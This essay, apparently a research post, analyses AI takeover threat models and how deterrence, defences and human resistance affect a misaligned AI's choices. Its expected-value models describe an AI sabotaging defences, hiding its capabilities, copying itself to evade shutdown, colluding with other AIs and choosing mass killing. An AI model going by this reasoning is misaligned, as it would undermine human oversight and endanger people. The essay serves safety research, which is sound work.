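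Human labour already works as a kind of dead man's switch. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop for lack of fuel and repairs, and the data centres would stop with them. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore be foolish to kill everyone now, even if it could. This protection disappears once robots can mine fuel, repair cables and make chips. It is absent from Vermeer's scenario because the paper assumes the rogue AI can function without human maintainers.

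An artificial dead man's switch can prolong an AI's dependence on humans. If timers control most of the world's large computing clusters, an AI has to build its own clusters or remove the timers before it can attack safely, and humans may catch it doing so. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, a five-year delay gives them about a 41% chance of catching it in time. But five years of good behavior also gives the AI's owners reasons to relax. They may ask it to help design new power stations, and after a few costly false alarms they may decide the timers aren't worth keeping.

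Dead man's switches are more useful if people treat the delay they create as temporary and use it to look for misalignment. If people take the AI's good behaviour as proof that the threat has worked, they will learn nothing from the delay, because an AI that is waiting for a chance to act also behaves well.

### Deterring governments instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) avoids many of these problems by aiming the threat at states instead of the AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from racing to dominate the world with AI. If one state tries, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Rivals have good reason to act because everyone is in danger if the project's makers lose control of the AI, and the makers may be able to dominate every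 other country if they keep control.

Hendrycks and colleagues model this on nuclear deterrence and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The threat is aimed at a government, which has cities and an economy to lose and knows that its rivals have spies and missiles. It is also made before the superintelligence exists, so it does not depend on what a superintelligence fears. If the threat works, it lowers the chance of a takeover because nobody builds the AI that would attempt one.

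A threat of sabotage does not deter an AI that already exists, and could even provoke one. For a misaligned AI inside a threatened project, a rival's bomb is one more way it could be shut down, which raises $h$ in the formula above. The AI would have more reason to hide how capable it had become, or to copy itself elsewhere before the sabotage began.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres and agreeing in advance on how sabotage would escalate. They are concerned with war between states, but distance from cities would also help against a rogue AI. People could destroy an isolated data centre without killing nearby residents, which makes the threat less deadly and more believable.

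### How language models respond to nuclear threats

Nobody has tested whether a threat of retaliation would restrain an AI that could take over the world, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

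Threats usually failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats or strikes, and after only 18% of moves that involved actual nuclear use or something more extreme. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it de-escalated.

The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. A dead man's switch cannot show this without causing the disaster it is meant to prevent. Believable threats also did not always lead to restraint. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly believable, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 playing itself was just as believable, but that game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, so they show only that believable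 threats can go with either outcome.

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. In games without one, it lost every match against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But the pattern fits Salib and Goldstein's argument well, since an AI due to be replaced on a set date would also face a deadline.

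The games also pushed the models towards aggression. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The models were playing characters in a contest with a winner, and their own survival was never at stake. Their behavior is at best weak evidence of how an AI would respond to a threat against itself.

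A larger study found that models turned to nuclear weapons less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending actual use, at 1.9%. These models gave one-off advice and had no opponent to beat, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. The study did not test how they would react to being threatened.

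Jensen and colleagues did find that the models were inconsistent. They put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The researchers also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

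This kind of inconsistency would be a serious problem for deterrence, because a threat has to restrain every copy of an AI that could start an attack. If 100 copies each decide independently and each has a 1% chance of ignoring the threat, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them attacks.

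## Do hardened infrastructure and biological defences deter an attack or make it larger?

Good defences, such as air filters, may deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. If an AI attacks anyway, they may still limit the harm. A threat of retaliation gives no such protection if even one copy of the AI ignores it. But an AI facing good defences might plan a larger attack instead of giving up.

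Buterin makes the case for defences in *My response to AI 2027*. His main objection is that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though its world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

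He accepts that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his biological measures do not protect against mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). But he thinks the risk of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

How much risk it takes to deter an AI depends on what peace is worth to it. Suppose a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing. If peace gives it 90% of what victory would, defences that cut its chance of success from 99% to 85% are enough to deter it. If its owner is about to replace it and peace is worth only 10% of victory, the same defences would not deter it. Buterin's argument therefore works best for an AI that already dominates the world economy, like the one in AI 2027, and worst for a less powerful AI that expects to be shut down.

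### Stopping a disease from spreading

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold. Rapid testing could cut it threefold, because infected people would learn immediately that they needed to quarantine, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give

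$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

An 18-fold cut in transmission would lower the reproduction number of a disease roughly as contagious as measles from 15 to about 0.83. Every 100 infected people would infect about 83 others, who would infect about 69, and the outbreak would fade.

The three figures are rough illustrations, and multiplying them assumes that each measure removes the same fraction of infections whether or not the others are in place. In practice the measures may overlap. Suppose that 12 of the 15 infections happen in public buildings and 3 at home, and that filters and quarantine only prevent infections in public. For filters alone to cut the total fourfold, they must reduce the 12 to 0.75. For quarantine alone to cut it threefold, it must reduce the 12 to 2. Together they almost eliminate infections in public, but the 3 at home remain, so the total is about 3.1. The immune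 boost lowers that to 2.1. The combined cut is about sevenfold instead of 18-fold, and the disease keeps spreading.

An attacker could also design a disease to get past the defences. Buterin's answer is early detection. Standard PCR tests can't find an unknown virus because they copy known genetic sequences. He expects more complex methods to spot unfamiliar sequences in the environment, which would make it hard for a biological weapon to spread worldwide undetected.

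A reproduction number below 1 does not protect the people whom the attacker infects directly. At 0.83, each of them leads to about five more infections before the chain dies out. To infect all 8 billion people, an AI would have to infect at least 1.3 billion itself, whereas a disease that spreads freely could start from a few cities. Infecting that many people in secret would be much harder, which is the effect Buterin wants. But the AI could still infect six million people by reaching one million directly, which might be enough to cripple a government.

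### Would the defences hold?

Buterin gives three preconditions for all this. Local authorities must run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and they must not all be controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one big contractor or develop some of their own technology. He wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and help them resist manipulation. This would help a great deal even if only the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions had them.

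Buterin's claim about hacking is bolder, because many security experts think defenders can only patch flaws as they turn up. He accepts that an attacker with a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws if nobody else had one. But he argues that once such tools are widely available, developers can use them to find flaws before releasing their software. Some flaws would remain in unimportant programs, or where it is hard to specify what a program should do. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

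Evidence from 2026 supports both his long-term hopes and his short-term fears. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. A formal proof covers every input its assumptions allow, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs somebody tries.

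The guarantees are still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to inputs under 64 MB, in a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. They rule out crashes and memory errors at the 239 points tested. A water plant's control system could meet that standard and still execute a forged command.

AI is finding software flaws faster than people can fix them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. They also report recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things.

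Anthropic's Project Glasswing looks for flaws in widely used software. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. These figures probably overstate the danger, because some findings are duplicates or mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that it traced to Anthropic.

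So secure software looks more achievable than it did when Buterin wrote, but the dangerous period before it arrives has already begun. An AI that expects defences to work has a reason to attack before they are ready.

### Who would build the defences?

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of AI 2027, reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where he and other researchers criticised it. He objects that by the time the defences are needed, the leading company and its AIs will have absorbed or crushed their rivals, leaving no friendly second-strongest AI to install the filters. Buterin's loyal assistants would not exist either, because nobody in the scenario's darker ending has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

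Abram Demski similarly argues that the new defensive technology would all come from AIs, and that the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If a defence could block their takeover, they could deliberately build a poor version or not invent it at all.

Tom Davidson replies that the AIs would find it hard to do this without being detected. Human experts could list the 50 most promising defences themselves and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, its developers could become suspicious and retrain it. Kokotajlo expects the AI to get away with it by funding impressive projects and neglecting the few that would stop it. He compares this to OpenAI, which he thinks faces little pressure even though it is not doing what outside experts would most recommend to prevent a concentration of power.

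Davidson concedes that a company probably wouldn't make such an effort. Lukas Finnveden thinks the effort would have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo accepts this but expects the company's leaders to trust their AI, so the disagreement is mostly about how suspicious people would be.

Formal proofs partly avoid the problem, because a fairly simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. But in a discussion of tools for verifying an AI's promises, Thane Ruthenis warns that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or people's misunderstanding of what it had proved. Some physical defences are easier to trust. An engineer can measure how many particles get through a filter, whereas an AI might be able to hide a delayed effect in a vaccine.

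Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubts that people would build the defences in time even without sabotage. He asks why, if defensive AI reliably stayed ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built one that could talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions. Even Covid-19 did not persuade governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences. More recently, many of the software flaws Anthropic found have remained unfixed even though the maintainers have been told about them.

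Buterin partly agrees. He says many of his measures are technically feasible but unrealistic on a short timeline, and that his argument becomes stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. Kokotajlo agrees about the timing.

Kokotajlo and Davidson differ more over how far behind the defenders can safely be. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader might think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their work. Davidson answers that a takeover and a large building programme would both take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. If Davidson is right, having even one company solve alignment would help a lot, and merging all AI projects into one would be a mistake.

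Several competing AIs would be less useful if all of them were misaligned. Finnveden thinks they could probably work together against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't side with people instead and expose the others in return for a reward. AIs plotting to break the law also have little reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden replies that AIs much smarter than people would probably find ways to communicate, and that people might eventually be unable to judge which of them to believe. Davidson's argument is more convincing as long as a plot leaves evidence that people can understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself to outside computers.

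### When a harder target draws a larger attack

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike, but doubts they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. The risk that a strike will partly fail deters an AI only if that failure could lead to its defeat. If the AI can still win by other means, the defences may just make the war longer.

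A commenter called Viliam says an AI might prepare for such a target by making precautions unfashionable, designing a virus that the common filters miss, and keeping a list of everyone who uses better filters. It could then release the virus, poison the water and send drones after the survivors, all at once.

A simple model shows when this kind of escalation pays. Suppose an AI can combine several methods of attack and needs only one of them to work. Each method works with probability $p$, independently of the others, but preparing it carries a 10% risk that people discover the whole plot. With $n$ methods, the AI's chance of success is

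$$0.9^n\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

If $p$ is 90% in an unprotected world, one method gives the AI an 81% chance of success, and adding a second lowers this slightly, so it uses one. If defences cut $p$ to 30%, one method gives only a 27% chance, but four give about 50%, the highest the AI can reach. The defences therefore lead the AI to use four methods instead of one, and reduce its best chance of success from 81% to about 50%.

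Whether the AI attacks depends on how much it values peace, assuming again that failure leaves it with nothing. If it values peace 60% as much as victory, it attacks the unprotected world but not the protected one. If it values peace 40% as much as victory, it attacks both, and uses more methods against the protected one.

Better detection changes this result. If each method carries a 30% risk of discovery, the best attack on the protected world uses two methods and has only a 25% chance of success. Even the AI that values peace at 40% of victory then does not attack. Defences therefore deter an attack when the AI has a lot to lose or a larger attack is hard to hide, but they make it larger when the AI has little to lose and can easily add methods.

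The defences also have to cover more than one weapon. If filters cut the virus's chance of working to 30% but drones still work 90% of the time, the AI can switch to drones and get back to an 81% chance.

A larger attack does not always mean more deaths. Almost everyone dies in the darker ending of AI 2027, so defences could hardly make that outcome worse, and killing a whole population is difficult even without them. The objection that defences lead to a larger attack is more serious if the AI would otherwise have taken control with little violence. For instance, an AI that could no longer hack a country's military command system might kill the commanders instead.

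### Why a filter is less provocative than a weapon

Passive protection gives an AI less reason to attack preemptively than a weapon does. Suppose an AI values peace at 100, striking first at 60 and being struck first at 20. Under Ellsberg's formula, it attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above (100 − 60)/(100 − 20), or 50%. Air filters that reduce the value of striking first to 40 raise that threshold to 75%. The filters don't lower the value of being struck first, because they can't be used to shut down an AI.

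Like the Thor and Jupiter missiles, a weapon that the AI could destroy by moving first has the opposite effect. If the weapon lowers the value of being struck to zero, the threshold falls to 40%. Building it may also convince the AI that people intend to use it, whereas a filter is plainly defensive, and Jervis thought such measures could reassure a rival.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He adds that a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting threats and turn it against people. Kokotajlo also prefers armour when it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour.

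Unlike filters, some protective measures also make it easier for people to act against an AI. Food stores and backup power would help people survive both an AI's attack and a shutdown of networks or electricity that their own government ordered to contain an AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts this as an advantage. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect it to do manageable harm, so the threat of one becomes more credible and should help deter an AI from trying to take over.

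But an AI that has not attacked anyone could see the same food stores as a sign that it is more likely to be shut down. The problem resembles Powell's finding that missile shields let a country push harder in a crisis. Gruetzemacher also proposes that governments shut down critical infrastructure only when an incident has done roughly as much damage as the shutdown would. If governments published such a rule and kept to it, a peaceful AI might have less to fear from their preparations.

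### RAND's exercises and the Rideout strategy

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises give some idea of what officials would want in a crisis. Smith and colleagues report that four groups, with 50 players in total, worked through the same scenario in 2025. It began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that the attack was carried out by AI agents that had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

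Before the players knew who was behind the attack, their options conflicted. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese aggression, perhaps against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Hardening critical infrastructure and military communications was among the few steps they thought worth taking in either case. Once they knew about the AI agents, many players feared that existing systems were already fatally compromised. They wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and players in one group said they would also need communications the AI had not infiltrated.

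No group played a version with infrastructure already hardened, so the exercises show what the players wished they had, not how much it would have helped. Smith and colleagues say future runs may include such investments. Those runs could show whether hardening helps people respond, but not whether it deters an AI, since the AI's behaviour is scripted.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose hardening as a way to keep the peace between states. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

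In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes how the United States could make its AI infrastructure more resilient by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating parts of it, so that no rival could expect to gain from attacking it. He considers this less provocative than the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which he thinks would encourage each side to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

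Between states, the case for hardening data centres follows Wohlstetter's reasoning about protected bombers. With a misaligned AI, hardening could backfire, because a data centre that a foreign government cannot disable may be equally hard for its own government to disable. Hidden and duplicated computers would help an AI defy a shutdown. Hardening hospitals, water supplies and food stores does not give the AI that advantage.

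Data centres could also be hardened more safely if people kept a physical way to cut their power. Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that all large power systems have a shutdown that people control by hand and that no cyberattack can bypass. The proposal would also require robots to get regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment to keep working, enforced by their hardware so that an AI could not override it with software.

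## If an attack comes, does the ability to resist raise the death toll?

Suppose deterrence has failed and a misaligned AI attacks. It could try to win with little violence, by seizing command systems and bribing or threatening the people who run them, or it could kill on a huge scale. The first-strike claim is that human strength makes mass killing more likely.

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living includes a chance of about 25% that everyone dies.

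### What Greenblatt's estimate consists of

Much of that toll would come after the AI had won. Greenblatt thinks the AI's industrial growth would kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of killing everyone. An AI might also kill people as an end in itself, perhaps because training had left it with strange preferences about humans. He puts the chance of extinction from this at 4%.

The remaining deaths come from the takeover itself, including killings to keep power after victory and deaths in failed attempts. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth has not caused extinction, the takeover kills about 25% of people and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the total expected death toll to around half of all people.

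Human resistance matters mainly to the takeover part. Even if the AI could win without killing anyone, his other figures imply that about a third of people would die.

These numbers are Greenblatt's guesses. He calls his notes low-effort and did not derive the numbers from a model or an experiment. He also thinks that whether the true figure is 25% or 90% should make little difference to what people do now. That seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but someone deciding whether to build armed shelters needs to know how many of the deaths would come from the AI killing people to prevent resistance.

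### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. His view that weaker AIs would kill more people depends on how far mass killing would improve their chances of winning.

Suppose, for example, that a strong AI has a 95% chance of success if it only seizes military and communications networks, and a 99% chance if it also kills most of the population. For a weak AI, the chances are 30% and 60%. Mass killing destroys workers and infrastructure that either AI could have used, so suppose it reduces the value of victory from 100 to 80. The strong AI then does better with the limited attack, which has an expected value of 95, compared with about 79 for mass killing. The weak AI does better with mass killing, which has an expected value of 48, compared with 30 for the limited attack.

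More generally, let $s_1$ be the chance that the limited attack succeeds, $s_2$ the chance that the massacre succeeds, and $c$ the share of victory's value that the massacre destroys. The AI prefers the massacre when

$$s_2(1-c) > s_1.$$

With these figures, the weak AI prefers it as long as it destroys less than half the value of victory, while the strong AI does so only if it destroys less than about 4%.

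Strengthening humanity can have the same effect as weakening the AI, but this depends on which kind of attack becomes harder. Defences that halved both of the weak AI's chances, to 15% and 30%, would give it no new reason to prefer mass killing. Secure military networks mostly reduce $s_1$, which pushes an attacker towards mass killing, while biological defences mostly reduce $s_2$. A country that protects its command systems but not its population could therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but deadlier.

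There is little direct evidence about any of this. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt says that human coups influenced his estimate, since they typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. A reader objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that some human rulers also need few of their citizens, such as those in countries where most wealth comes from minerals. He added that killing many people early would provoke a stronger response when the AI could instead keep gaining power quietly. This second argument holds only if the AI has time to wait, which it would not if it expected its owner to replace it soon.

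### Survivors who could try again

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) why an AI that cared nothing for people might leave no one alive. Most of his reasons concern resources. The AI might burn living things for energy, or capture so much sunlight that the Earth froze. He also gives a strategic reason. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find the second a real threat even if it had nothing to fear from people themselves. Soares thinks the AI would probably find it easier to kill everyone than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever they built next.

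This helps explain why an attacker might target people who have done nothing to it. The AI cannot easily tell which engineers will matter in ten years, and survivors who are harmless alone may be dangerous once they find one another. If any large group with a chip factory can start again, killing a few leaders achieves little.

However, this argument only gives an AI a reason to destroy industrial society, not to kill every last person. Destroying industrial society would probably kill most people anyway, but a few hundred thousand survivors in scattered villages could not make advanced chips for generations, so an AI worried about a rival would gain little by hunting them down.

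Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a chance more like 50% than 99%. Like Greenblatt, he argued that even a very slight concern for people could save them, because killing them would, by his estimate, increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A very powerful AI could also protect itself from the survivors for less than a trillionth of its resources.

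Christiano thought AI was more likely to kill people through conflict than through indifference. A weak AI might threaten governments to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or it might be unable to make people harmless without killing them. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction was a struggle between powerful AIs. An AI that seized resources from people and grew a few days faster than its rival could end up with a much larger share of everything. People would die as bystanders in such a war, so their ability to resist would have little to do with their deaths.

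Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also said his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and declined to argue there about whether an AI would care about them.

In a list of estimates from the same year, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which again implies about a 50% chance of mass death if a takeover happens. Soares remained more pessimistic. In a 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, as Lawfare reports. Replying to Greenblatt's notes, Soares wrote that any weak preference an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping existing people alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy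 it.

Christiano and Greenblatt disagree mostly about AIs so strong that human resistance makes no difference. Their views on weaker AIs are close. Christiano is more hopeful about survival, but he accepts a central part of the first-strike claim, that an AI has more reason to kill people who can still hurt it.

### What might hold an attacker back

Greenblatt notes that sparing people may let an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. A general who has agreed to help in return for power, for example, will probably change sides if the AI releases a disease that could kill the general's children. Allies are most useful to an AI when people can still resist, because it then needs someone to open locked buildings or talk a government out of a counterattack. An AI that can win without help does not have this reason to spare people.

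AI's current dependence on human labour is another reason for restraint, because an AI that killed the workers who keep it running would eventually stop running too. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, points out that advanced chips last about five to seven years and that replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced workers. The AI could practise the missing skills first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. The argument assumes that the AI cares about the long term, since one that didn't might accept its own destruction.

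Forecasts of how long this protection will last differ widely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. In January 2026 she thought AI might reach that point within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), she debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee gives AI self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He thinks robots still handle objects too clumsily and break down too often. Cotra thinks their main weakness is software, which AI progress could fix sooner.

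Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee does not object. That is at most about 1% of humanity, so dependence on labour would not by itself protect everyone else. But an attacker cannot easily kill billions and spare the people it needs. If an AI needed 50 million workers and a disease killed 90% of people at random, the AI would lose 45 million of those workers. The remaining five million would be short of food and medicine. To avoid this, the AI would have to protect its workers in advance, which someone might notice.

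The number of workers the AIs need also affects the balance of power. Cotra thinks that AIs could plausibly take over while they still depended on people for key physical tasks, and those people could threaten to stop work. Once the AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people, she says, a small group of captives or willing defectors could do the work. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low while robots remain imperfect, because the jobs are spread around the world, and an AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine.

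A weak AI's dependence on people partly offsets the danger it poses, because an AI that cannot win without a massacre may also need too many people alive to carry one out. The weak AI in the example above gives up the massacre if it would destroy more than half the value of victory. An AI would be most dangerous if it no longer needed human workers but human armies could still threaten it. That would happen if robots replaced workers before the AI gained an overwhelming military advantage.

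It would also be immensely hard, though not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A RAND team led by Vermeer reached this conclusion in a 2025 study, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

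The team found that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also need to keep working without human support, because it would have to take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, because it could kill the survivors at any time in the following centuries. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore limits deaths during the attack more than deaths afterwards. It also does little to rule out an attack that kills billions but falls far short of extinction. But if some people are likely to survive whatever the AI does, the AI has to be able to cope with survivors, which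 weakens its reason to try to kill everyone.

### Total war and limited war

Human wars usually stop short of extermination partly because both sides observe some limits. Goldstein argues that many of those limits would be missing from a war between humans and AIs. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely, while in a limited war it may only want better terms in a later settlement. Goldstein models the choice between total and limited war as a game, with the row player's payoff listed first.

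| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if both hold back, but holding back is a mistake if the other side fights a total war. Let $t$ be the chance that the other side does so. Holding back is worth $0.4(1-t)$, and fighting a total war is worth $0.1t + 0.3(1-t)$. Holding back is therefore better only when $t$ is below one half.

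Schelling argues that enemies manage this through focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion. When two people can win a prize by silently choosing the same positive whole number, they tend to choose 1. Similarly, armies have stopped at coastlines and refrained from using gas because each side expected the other to recognise the same limit.

A limit works best when it protects both sides. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that the United States should aim at enemy forces rather than cities, because this would give an opponent the strongest reason to spare American cities.

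An AI may have no cities that humans could offer to spare in return for their own, and if any copy of it can fight, it has no civilians to spare either. It also would not fear a biological attack in return for its own. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so even a careful human attack on the AI could kill many people. Goldstein concludes that such a war might move inescapably towards total war.

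He suggests three ways to create the missing limits. Borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, he proposes a published list that names, for each human city, the computing cluster people would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. Developers could also keep civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones. Governments could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be fought over its borders.

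A threat to destroy a computing cluster if the AI destroys a city works only if people can still carry it out after losing the city. This is one way the ability to resist could make an attack less deadly, since people who cannot retaliate have nothing to offer in exchange for restraint. The threat must also target something the AI needs, and an AI with many backups may not need any one cluster.

Shutdown is the larger difficulty, because for many misaligned AIs it would be as complete a defeat as total war. If the AI expects people to switch it off as soon as they can, it will put $t$ well above one half, even if people promise to spare particular clusters.

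### Would surrender save lives?

If resistance makes an attacker kill more people, surrender might save lives. One objection is that surrender gives the AI nearly all the power at once, so people could not make it keep its promises.

But surrender can save lives even if the AI's promises are worthless. Suppose that an attack has begun, and that fighting on would kill 25% of people and give them a 20% chance of winning. If they lose, a share $g$ of the survivors die under the AI's rule. If they surrender immediately, the same share $g$ of the whole population dies. The expected share of deaths from fighting on is

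$$0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75 \times g = 0.25 + 0.6g.$$

Fighting leads to more deaths than surrender whenever $g$ is below about 63%. If $g$ is 30%, in line with Greenblatt's estimate for industrial growth, then 43% of people die if they fight and 30% die if they surrender. If Soares is right and $g$ is close to 100%, about 85% die if they fight and almost everyone dies if they surrender.

The answer depends mainly on how the AI would treat people who could no longer threaten it. Surrender would help if the AI was killing people because they were a threat, but it wouldn't stop the AI from building over the farmland they need to survive.

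The AI would also have to trust the people who surrendered never to build another superintelligence, and nobody can promise that for eight billion people. They could make the promise more believable by dismantling chip factories and handing over their weapons, but each of those steps would also remove a way to make the AI keep its own promises.

An AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, whatever it had promised, which could make surrender safer for a time. If Cotra is right, this protection might last less than a decade, but Lee would expect it to last much longer.

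If governments have a reputation for surrendering, an AI has more reason to threaten them, and perhaps to kill some people to show that it is serious. Players in Baliga and Sjöström's model similarly make more demands when they expect the other side to back down. Being ready to surrender could therefore reduce the deaths in each attack while making attacks more common.

### An illustration with three levels of resistance

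The table below uses invented figures to show how the chance of an attack and its death toll might change as people become better able to resist. At the low level, the AI can usually win without killing many people. At the middle level, people can threaten the AI but can't deter most attacks. At the high level, an attack would kill a great many people but would seldom look worth trying.

| Capacity to resist | Chance of attack | Share killed in an attack | Expected deaths from attacks |
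|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Middling | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| High | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |

Moving from low to middling capacity makes attacks a third less likely but doubles the expected deaths. At high capacity, expected deaths fall to less than a third of what they were at low capacity, although an attack would then kill more people than at either lower level. The first-strike claim therefore holds when capacity rises from low to middling, and the deterrence claim holds when it rises from middling to high.

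A middling capacity to resist is so dangerous here because attacks remain common. It would be safer than a low capacity if it brought the chance of an attack below 20%. Even a high capacity would save lives only if it kept that chance below about 17%.

These totals leave out deaths after a successful takeover. Suppose that attacks succeed 90% of the time at the low level, 50% at the middling level and 10% at the high level. Suppose also that 30% of the survivors die after a successful takeover, again in line with Greenblatt's estimate for industrial growth. Expected deaths at the low level are then

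$$0.60 \times (0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.30 \times 0.80) \approx 25\%.$$

The next table repeats this calculation for each level, and also shows what happens if the AI goes on to kill everyone.

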